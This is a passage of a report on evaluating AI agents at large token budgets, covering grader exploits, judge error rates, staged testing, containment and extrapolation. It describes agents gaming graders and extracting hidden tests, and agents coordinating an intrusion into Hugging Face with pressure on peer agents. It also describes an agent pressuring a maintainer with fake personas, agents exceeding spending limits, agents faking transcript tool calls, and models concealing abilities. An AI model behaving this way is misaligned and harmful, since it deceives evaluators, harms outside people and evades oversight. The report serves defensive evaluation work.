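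Du changed only the prompts within each experiment, but the first result was still misleading because the same time limit affected the groups unequally. A misbehaviour test can go wrong in the same way. If announcing a limit makes an agent work more slowly, a 20-minute cutoff will stop it earlier in the job, perhaps before it reaches the obstacle that could lead it to cheat. The announcement would then seem to improve its behaviour.

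Evaluators can avoid this by removing time limits that aren't part of the experiment and recording interrupted runs separately from failures. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found that 22 of 81 coding runs stopped by a time limit had already produced a correct solution.

### Prompts, countdowns and feedback

Wording can change the measured rate, as it did in *INFERENCEBENCH*, so an evaluator who extends a test should not change the rules, the hints, the description of the grader or any text the agent might find while working. KIberblick notes that comments in the checking script for Du's first experiment mentioned the purpose of the study. The comments were the same for every group, but an agent could have read them differently depending on its prompt.

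A visible countdown, unlike a single announcement, adds new text to the conversation on every turn. Nabi and colleagues compared a countdown with an equally frequent but meaningless log message and found almost identical success rates, 58.0% and 58.7%. With 138 runs in each group, they could have missed a modest effect. A countdown might matter more in a long run, where an agent can see a deadline approaching after hours of failure.

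The evaluator can look for deadline pressure by plotting violations against tokens remaining as well as tokens used. If violations become common after 9 million tokens when the announced limit is 10 million, and after 90 million when it is 100 million, the agent is probably reacting to the approaching limit. If they become common at about 9 million tokens under both limits, something that builds up during the run is a better explanation.

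Oracle feedback can lower the misbehaviour rate, because an agent that learns its answer is correct stops and has no later chances to misbehave. It can also raise the rate, because an agent repeatedly told that it is wrong may turn to shortcuts and can use the feedback to probe the grader. The evaluator should keep feedback the same at every budget or randomise it as another experimental variable.

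### What counts as a violation

Judges can disagree about a run even when they agree on what the agent did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to check 8,600 real coding sessions for agents overselling their success or weakening oversight without permission. In one session, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" on a page it couldn't open. The paper classed this as overselling, but as a close call and not severe. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions in the public part of the data, and a looser threshold would give a higher rate for the same agents.

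Under some definitions of misbehaviour, the number of violations depends on the budget. These researchers count a case as severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. An agent that the scaffold stops early may never release anything, so severe cases could become more common with a larger budget even if the agent's conduct stays the same. Their rubric for overselling also judges an agent by its worst claim, even if the agent later corrects it, so a longer run can only add to the count. A judge that read only the final report might record fewer violations in long runs, because the agent had time to correct itself. For a budget experiment, it is safer to define violations by what the agent did and when.

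False alarms make a real effect harder to detect. Suppose a judge catches every violation but also flags 2% of clean runs. If 2% of runs in one group and 4% in the other contain violations, the judge will flag about 4% and 6%. The doubling then looks like a 50% increase, and the evaluator needs about 1,900 runs per group instead of 1,140 to detect it. False alarms can also create the appearance of an effect where none exists. If the judge reads each run in pieces of 10 million tokens and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean pieces, it will flag 0.5% of clean runs that are 10 million tokens long and 4.9% of those that are 100 million tokens long.

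Repeating the judgements is a useful but limited check, because a judge can make the same mistake twice. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 labelled how coding agents reported their work, without knowing which model had written each report or whether the work had passed. A second round of labels on 209 steps agreed with the first 94.5% of the time, which is good consistency. For a budget experiment, people should also review a sample of flagged and unflagged runs from every group. The evaluator can insert known violations early and late in copies of clean runs to measure how many the judge misses at each run length. Where possible, the judge shouldn't see the limit or the countdown, since knowing an agent was short of tokens could affect how it interprets an ambiguous action.

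## Scoring runs in which the agent cheated

When an agent fools the grader, the grader records a success even though the run contains a violation. An evaluator who plots the grader's successes and counts violations separately may therefore treat some runs as evidence of both ability and misbehaviour.

The overlap probably grows with the budget, because a longer run gives the agent time for more elaborate exploits and more submissions to probe the grader. Oracle feedback can also hide ability because the run ends at the first accepted answer, so an agent that cheats successfully at 3 million tokens never reaches the honest solution it might have found at 20 million.

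### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It used its standard software tasks and ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested on that scaffold.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

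METR then estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a much bigger difference than the sevenfold one AISI found between its two token caps.

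The scoring choice matters so much because a long horizon depends on results from a few long tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative ones. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining runs barely constrained the upper end of the estimate. Counting the cheating runs as successes pushed the horizon well beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

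METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate is partly a result of how the test was set up.

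### Success, failure or exclusion

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds honestly in 40, fools the grader in 15 and fails in 45.

| Treatment of the 15 runs | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 55% | How often does the agent satisfy this grader? |
| Count as failures | 40% | How often does the agent succeed honestly? |
| Exclude | 40 of 85, or 47% | How often does the agent succeed when it doesn't cheat? |

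The 55% figure should concern a company that checks its agents' work with similar tests, because those tests would accept all 15 cheats. The figure is usually a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because finding the secret text in the grader's own files doesn't help an agent break into a real server. But if the agent enters the target through a real security flaw that the task's designers overlooked, an attacker could do the same, so an evaluator measuring hacking ability should count the run as a success.

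The 40% figure suits a company that wants to know how much usable work the agent will produce. But it can understate ability, since the agent might have succeeded in some of those 15 runs without cheating. That is a serious weakness if the evaluator wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

Excluding runs in which the agent cheated can change the mix of tasks being scored. The next table splits the same 100 runs equally between easy and hard tasks, with most of the cheating on the hard ones.

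| Tasks | Runs | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Success rate after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 35 | 2 | 73% |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 13 | 14% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 15 | 47% |

Easy tasks made up half of the original runs but 56% of those left after excluding runs in which the agent cheated. Restoring equal weight to the two groups lowers the overall rate from 47% to 43%. Even 43% may overestimate what the agent could do honestly, because the agent may have cheated mainly in runs where the honest approach was already failing.

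The honest success rate would be 40% if none of the 15 cheating runs would otherwise have succeeded, and 55% if all of them would have. The first two treatments therefore give lower and upper bounds on honest ability, provided the evaluator caught every cheat and none of the 45 failures came from an agent wasting its budget on a failed exploit.

### Reporting the range at every budget

The evaluator should report all three figures at each budget, because the gap between them can change the shape of the capability curve. The next table extends the invented example to smaller budgets.

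| Tokens per run | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Cheats as failures | Cheats excluded | Cheats as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| 10 million | 35 | 5 | 35% | 37% | 40% |
| 100 million | 40 | 15 | 40% | 47% | 55% |

The last tenfold increase in budget raised the success rate reported by the grader by 15 points, almost as much as the 19 points from the previous increase. Honest successes rose by only 5 points, compared with 15 for the previous increase. Two-thirds of the latest gain therefore came from cheating, but an evaluator who saw only the grader's results would think the agent was still improving rapidly.

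A wide range at the largest budget also shows where the test needs repair. More runs with the same grader would make each of the three figures more precise but wouldn't narrow the range.

### More attempts against a flawed grader

A grader can also accept a wrong answer that the agent submitted in good faith, such as a program with a bug that the tests miss. Repeated attempts make these errors more likely to affect the score, too.

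Suppose each independent attempt has a probability p of being correct. The grader accepts every correct answer and a share f of wrong ones, so it accepts any given attempt with probability s = p + (1 − p)f. If the agent stops at the first accepted answer, its chance of finishing with a correct one within N attempts is

S(N) = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

This is a simple case of a formula in Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) that also allows for graders that reject correct answers. The result can't exceed p/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, however large N becomes. The table uses a grader that accepts 2% of wrong answers.

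| Attempts | Easier task (p = 5%): accepted | Easier task: correct | Harder task (p = 0.5%): accepted | Harder task: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 37% | 22% | 4% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 72% | 92% | 18% |

A 2% grader error rate is usually harmless for a single attempt. But on the harder task, the grader accepts four wrong answers for every correct one, so after 100 attempts the benchmark would report 92% success when the true figure is 18%.

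Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in small programming exercises. They ran solutions that had passed a benchmark's original tests against a much larger hidden set. Weaker models' solutions failed the hidden tests more often. Some of these models, even with unlimited attempts filtered by the original tests, would not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers assigned a penalty for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation were free.

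Experts found a similar pattern in mathematics when they rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Mining or Synthesis?*). They rejected 28% of the answers to problems where two attempts were enough to get an accepted answer, and 49% of the answers to problems that took five to eight attempts.

The problems that took more attempts were also harder, so the extra attempts didn't necessarily make any given answer less reliable. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the gap between automatic and human marking persisted as the number of attempts changed, and that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks. Both findings fit the formula, in which an accepted answer is as likely to be correct on the hundredth attempt as on the first. A larger budget is more harmful on hard tasks because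 it gives the grader more chances to accept an answer there.

### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which might come from tests or from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers). If a score reflects true quality plus some error, the winner will tend to be an answer whose error was in its favour. The larger n is, the more the winner's score overestimates its quality.

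Selecting answers by an imperfect score may still improve quality for a while, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that selecting too hard eventually makes the true result worse, as measured by a "gold-standard" reward model used in place of human judges. The score itself does not reveal the decline. According to Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, the highest-scoring of n answers scores at least as well as a fresh random answer with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for n = 99, however poor that answer really is.

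A recent analysis by Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explains when the decline begins. Best-of-n picks a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. For scores that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln n). With few answers the means matter most, but with many the standard deviations do. If correct answers (c) score higher on average but wrong answers (w) vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

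n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For example, suppose correct answers average 8 points with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives an n* of about 90, at which the best answer of each kind scores about 11. With 10 answers, the best correct one scores higher, at roughly 10.1 against 9.3, but with 1,000 the best wrong one does, at roughly 12.4 against 11.7. These figures are approximate, partly because they ignore how many of the answers are correct.

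Yano and colleagues checked the theory against reward-model scores for mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem from each model tested. Correct answers scored higher on average, the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell as n increased.

The analysis assumes independent answers, which exploit a grader's mistakes only by luck. An agent that studies the grader and revises its work can look for those mistakes deliberately, so it will probably exploit more of them over a long run. The search program that discarded a real C compiler in favour of a lookup table shows that the wrong work can earn a high score.

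### How common exploitable graders are

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for weak graders after noticing, while reviewing one benchmark, that agents could bypass over 15% of its graders. They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass without doing the intended work. More than 40,000 runs produced 395 suspect tasks. After further runs, automatic classification and manual spot checks, they confirmed that 331 of the 1,860 tasks (about 18%) were exploitable. The share ranged from 13% to 24% across the benchmarks and was 16% for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

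The most common exploit, found in 2,243 of the 3,632 confirmed cheating runs, was a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Other agents faked the expected output, read the answer key or replaced system programs. The weaknesses were in individual tasks and not in the shared testing software, so maintainers can't fix them all with one patch.

The 18% is the share of tasks on which an agent told to cheat could do so successfully, so it is weak evidence of how often agents cheat without being asked. Even when told to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its second-stage runs, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true share of exploitable tasks could be higher than 18%, since a stronger model, or one with a larger budget, might find exploits that these runs missed.

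### Auditing a grader

An audit should start before the test. Desai and colleagues accept a task only if a human-written reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. Another agent can search the grader for exploits beforehand. For a large-budget test, this agent should get at least as many tokens as the agents under test, because a brief search may miss an exploit that takes hundreds of steps.

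The evaluator also needs held-out tests whose results the agent never sees during a run. If the agent can submit 50 times and see the result each time, it can learn what the tests check. A second set, applied once to the final submission, can reveal answers that fit only the first set. A failure on the second set doesn't prove cheating, since the program may just have a bug, so someone still has to read the transcript.

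Reviewers should read the transcripts of successful runs, starting with successes on the hardest tasks and those that appeared only at the largest budgets. Reviewers need to see the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Bercovich and colleagues tested a language-model judge at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of cheating runs when it saw the full reasoning, 62% after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and 44% when it saw only tool calls and their results.

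The invented set of 100 runs has 40 honest successes. A judge with those error rates would count about 41 successes as honest if it saw the full reasoning, and about 46 if it saw only actions. The "cheats as failures" figure is therefore no longer a lower bound when reviewers miss enough cheating.

Adding more judges may not help much. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Rao and colleagues found that the two model judges rejected only 24% and 13% of the accepted answers to the hardest problems, while human experts rejected 49%. The human check on unflagged runs is therefore especially important for hard tasks.

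Evaluators can test how well they detect cheating by planting known exploits in tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 command-line tasks, using exploits that include hidden solutions and readable tests, so that researchers can reliably detect whether an agent used them. This method can't detect exploits that nobody planted.

Such checks will still matter if visible cheating becomes rare. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which may be a real improvement. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, but warned that much less visible misbehaviour in a later model could mean it had learned to evade detection.

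After finding an exploit, the evaluator should repair the grader and rescore all the saved submissions, which takes little effort and shows which earlier successes still pass. New runs should follow, because an agent that stopped after a successful cheat might have solved the task if the grader had rejected the cheat. The evaluator should rerun every model with the same number of runs and the same budgets, since a stricter grader can also make the task harder for agents that never cheated. Reviewers then need to read the new successes in case the agents have found another exploit.

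## Running large-budget tests without causing harm

Most of the cheating described so far only spoiled a score. But an agent with a large budget has time to search well beyond its grader, and it may reach computers owned by people outside the test. It may also save its remaining budget, share it with other agents or try to enlarge it. The evaluator may not notice any of this for days, because long runs produce more text than anyone can read.

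### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did between July 7 and July 13. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with different budgets, and many ran for several days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

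OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but on July 8 some of them found ways to leave messages for one another. The main message board had over 50 users within a few hours. The attack dominated the board on July 11. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. By then, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

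The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer (the program that would grade them) or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted task solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail.

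The agents didn't need to attack anyone to get a high score. Within hours of starting the board, they worked out how to generate the answers the scorer expected. They believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up a transcript check, and METR believes the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

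Many agents recognised that the attack broke the rules. One reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

The agents also treated their budgets as a shared resource. The one that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed work by hundreds of others. It often appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks but could help the rest. Some recruiters applied heavy pressure. When one agent was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, another told it that its score was already lost and that the experiment would save hundreds. METR saw some agents crash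 or end their own runs in such experiments.

This kind of cooperation also invalidates comparisons between budgets. If agents with small and large budgets can exchange work, a success under a small cap may depend on tokens another agent used. An agent may also fail because it gave up its own chance of success in order to help the others.

### What a smaller test could have shown

A long enough test of one agent on an impossible task would probably have revealed the first part of this behaviour. The agent that started the main board probed its surroundings for at least seven hours before it wrote to anyone. By then it had concluded that it could not solve its task in the intended way. A one-hour test could easily have ended before that point.

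The same test with only one agent could not have shown cooperation. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. An evaluator therefore couldn't have predicted the group's results by multiplying one agent's results by 1,200.

Starting a message board may be rare even if most agents would join one. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in it. An evaluator could use little compute to test whether an agent would join, by placing an invented message from another agent in a sealed environment and recording whether the tested agent replies or follows orders. Ten runs would be plenty if the true rate were near 90%. The rate may well be lower, since agents already using the board were probably more willing than average.

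OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Its agents had used improvised message boards in training since May. On July 4, heavy agent activity caused an outage, and over the next few days OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw the agents had exploited and deleted the messages they had left. It approved a restart on July 7, and agents were communicating again by the following afternoon. Fixing one flaw had not stopped the agents from looking for another. A pilot with a few dozen agents might have revealed this before the full relaunch.

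### AISI's test on the open internet

Another incident later that month involved far fewer agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run, and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

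In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that agents came close to succeeding in several cases.

The nine runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The one-in-five figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an isolated agent would misbehave.

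A faulty prompt contributed to the problem by leading the agent, in a number of runs, to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, and AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. The agent's beliefs are hard to establish. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test.

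In October, AISI replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Confusion about what was real therefore probably doesn't fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so their behaviour outside tests may not have improved as much.

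AISI discovered the problem only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. It is now adding monitoring that follows each run live and can block actions outside the agent's task.

### Raising the budget in stages

Evaluators can find many of these problems cheaply by starting with small tests. The table gives one possible plan for building up to a test of 100 agents with 100 million tokens each, at 85 cents per million tokens.

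| Stage | Agents | Tokens per agent | Cost | What to check before continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, isolated | 1 million | $17 | The tasks and grader work as intended |
| 2 | 20, isolated | 10 million | $170 | Agents stay within the task |
| 3 | 20, in the shared environment | 10 million | $170 | Agents don't make unsanctioned contact |
| 4 | 20, in the shared environment | 100 million | $1,700 | Behaviour holds up over long runs |
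| 5 | 100, in the shared environment | 100 million | $8,500 | |

Together, the first four stages cost about a quarter as much as the last one. Each stage changes only one thing, so the evaluator has a good idea of what caused any new behaviour. Impossible tasks contributed to both July incidents, so the early stages should include a few, each with an honest way for the agent to finish.

A stage without misbehaviour is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Twenty independent runs without misbehaviour are still consistent with a rate as high as about 14%. In stages 3 and 4, the 20 agents share an environment, so they may count as only one observation. The early stages help the evaluator find problems, but the last stage still needs an environment that limits the damage if misbehaviour first appears there.

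OpenAI took a similar approach to training after the Hugging Face attack. TechSpot reports that the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.

### Keeping agents off the live internet

AISI sensibly allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so an offline test may understate what they could do. But an evaluator can often put copies of the necessary software and documents inside a sealed environment. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, tried this on a platform where one agent tries to improve another AI model. When the agent could change only the training data, the resulting model solved 7 fewer of 267 benchmark attempts than the original if the agent worked offline, and 5 fewer if it had normal network access. A single run of each kind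 can't establish how much working offline reduces an agent's performance, but these two give no sign of a large reduction.

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models' internet access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

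If a test needs a real website, the evaluator can allow access to only that site and record why. Cutting off the internet doesn't stop agents from communicating inside the test environment, so the evaluator should also list every system that more than one agent can reach.

### Metering spending independently

An agent should not be able to change its own budget limit or usage record. In RSIGym, a separate service checks the remaining budget before each paid request, records the cost afterwards and refuses further requests once the budget is spent. Even so, live monitoring detected one agent using model access outside its spending limit, and Meng and colleagues stopped the run and excluded it from their results.

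Uncounted computation can also distort a capability curve. If an agent solves a task with 10 million recorded tokens and 20 million unrecorded ones, the curve shows its success at a third of the budget it used. The evaluator should compare the test's token count with the bills for every account the agents could access.

ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes an outsider who spent METR's credits for three weeks, at an average of about $29,000 a day. METR did not notice because its ordinary work also used large volumes of tokens. An alarm for unusually heavy use is of little help to an organisation that regularly uses this many tokens. A better alarm would compare each day's spending with the cost of the tests planned for that day.

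### Deciding in advance when to stop

The evaluator should write down the conditions for stopping before the test begins. Once a run has cost thousands of dollars, it is tempting to explain away a warning and let the run finish. Reasonable grounds for halting every agent include:

- contact with any system outside an approved list
- communication between agents that should be isolated
- an attempt to alter a budget or log, or to tamper with the grader
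- spending more than 10% above the plan
- a failure of the monitoring system.

Halting only the agent that broke a rule may not be enough, because other agents may already have what it found. In the Hugging Face attack, the share of agents on the board that took part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way to read the company's files. The person on duty therefore needs the authority to halt the whole test without waiting for approval, and a way to halt it that works even if the agents have tampered with their own machines.

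Halting a test quickly matters more as the number of agents grows. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project wrote nearly 1.5 billion tokens an hour. If halting a project of that size took an hour, as it did at AISI, the agents would write another 1.5 billion tokens before they stopped. OpenAI's November document describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, which would reduce that to about 14 million.

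Stopping a run after a violation loses less information about misbehaviour than it might seem, because the evaluator already knows when the first violation occurred. The results should still list the run as stopped rather than failed.

Before restarting, the evaluator should check that the new safeguards would have caught the original problem. After a model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI did this by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low severity. A replay covers only known kinds of misbehaviour, so the test should also restart at one of the smaller stages.

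### Reviewing millions of tokens

Evaluators can't rely on scores to choose which runs to read. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark score can conceal dangerous actions. Reading every transcript in full isn't practical either. A transcript of 13 million tokens contains roughly 10 million words, which would take one person about 16 working weeks to read at 250 words a minute.

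*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a tool for reviewing a run of almost that length. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to answer a machine-learning research question and write a paper on it. The main agent launched sub-agents 79 times. The sub-agents used 89% of the tokens, so someone who read only the main agent's transcript would have missed most of the run.

Transect puts the main agent's outputs on a timeline, then adds facts from the log, such as token use, compactions, messages from people, and when each sub-agent started and finished. Language models label what the main agent was doing at each point, using categories the evaluator defined in advance. Each label links to the original text, so a reviewer can check a suspicious stretch directly.

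In the demonstration, Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of outputs. Writing and reviewing the paper used roughly three-quarters of the tokens, while only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the labelling may have missed some because each output could have only one label. Opus 4.7 may also have made the same mistakes in all five rounds, especially since it did the research too.

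The researchers also traced files that passed between agents, which could help an evaluator find unsanctioned cooperation. They found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, but could not classify the purpose of 558 of them. An evaluator could use such a list to choose which exchanges to read, but could not conclude that the unread ones were harmless.

Automated searches can also miss whole groups of runs. Anthropic used an AI agent to find cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts. This uncovered three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August. Recording every run's network settings from the start would make such a gap less likely.

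Agents may tamper with the transcripts that evaluators use as evidence. METR found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. The fakes it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Evaluators should keep a second log of network traffic and commands on a system the agents can't reach, and compare it with the transcripts.

### What an investigation costs

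Reviewing a test after something goes wrong can be expensive. In the METR investigation, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they used about $400,000 of free model credits to analyse the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. That is about $300 per transcript, compared with $85 for a 100-million-token run of Claude Opus.

Even with that much computation, the investigators could not check everything. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. It initially missed a large amount of data for one draft figure, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

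A full investigation would also have to find out how training produced the behaviour. METR has acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, although a narrower first inquiry can provide the basic facts sooner. Evaluators should therefore set aside money and staff time for review before choosing the number of runs. A team that can afford 1,000 long runs but can properly review only 100 should probably start with 100.

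## From affordable runs to a stated bound

Most evaluators can't afford to test at the budget of the richest actor they are worried about. They have to test at a smaller budget and work out what the results imply about the larger one.

### What successes and failures prove

A genuine success at any budget proves that the model can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence, because an agent that fails with 50 million tokens might succeed with 60 million. A score at a finite budget is therefore only a lower bound on capability. To get an upper bound, the evaluator needs a curve of score against budget that has stopped rising, a model of how that curve continues, or a margin wide enough to cover any capability the test missed.

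A plateau is the most convincing of these, but some curves never reach one, and METR notes that a "score at the plateau" is then undefined. A plateau can also come from the scaffold. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks, using several scaffolds with the same token budgets. When the model made independent attempts, it solved 80% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, which looks like a plateau. When it could revise its code using feedback, it solved 58% with 1,000 tokens, 93% with 5,000, and at least 97.8% with 20,000. An evaluator who compared the two scaffolds only at the smallest budget would have picked the worse one for larger budgets. The test had few tasks and tiny budgets by the standards of agent tests, but the same mistake is possible at any scale.

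Every upper bound also assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a sufficiently perceptive model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, so behavioural tests alone can't establish that the ability is missing unless the model cooperates. The paper predicts that giving a model more tokens won't help an evaluator detect that it is hiding an ability, although giving the evaluator more resources might. It also predicts that small random changes to a concealing model's parameters should make it revert to its real answers. These predictions are theoretical, but evaluators can't tell from a flat curve alone whether a model has reached its limit or is holding back.

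### Extrapolating from 50 million tokens to 500 million

AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million can show how an extrapolation works. Going from 2 million to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or 4.64 doublings, so each doubling adds 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continues, the success rate at a budget of B million tokens is

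y(B) = 30 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 50)

Going to 500 million takes another 3.32 doublings, which gives 48%.

The straight line would pass 100% at about 410 billion tokens, so it must fail by then, and it may fail much sooner. The table shows how much the forecast changes under other assumptions that fit the same two measurements.

| Assumption | Forecast at 500 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Each doubling keeps adding 5.4 points | 48% |
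| Each doubling beyond 50 million adds 2 points | 37% |
| The model lacks a necessary skill on 60% of the tasks | At most 40% |
| Success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve | 66% |
| A better scaffold needs half as many tokens | 53% |
| A better scaffold needs a tenth as many tokens | 66% |

A third measurement, at 25 million tokens, would narrow the choice of forecast. The straight line implies a success rate of about 25% at that budget. If the evaluator measured 28% instead, the last doubling of the budget would have added only 2 points, and the forecast of 37% would be more plausible. *When Agents Slow Down* supports some caution about the straight line, because agents working on its 14 open-ended problems gained less from extra tokens at the largest budgets.

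Chance also makes the forecast uncertain. If the two success rates come from 100 independent runs, the 48% forecast has a margin of error of about 15 points, even if the trend really is a straight line. Extrapolation magnifies errors in the slope, so more runs at the existing budgets would reduce the forecast's error, but a few runs at a much larger budget may reduce it more.

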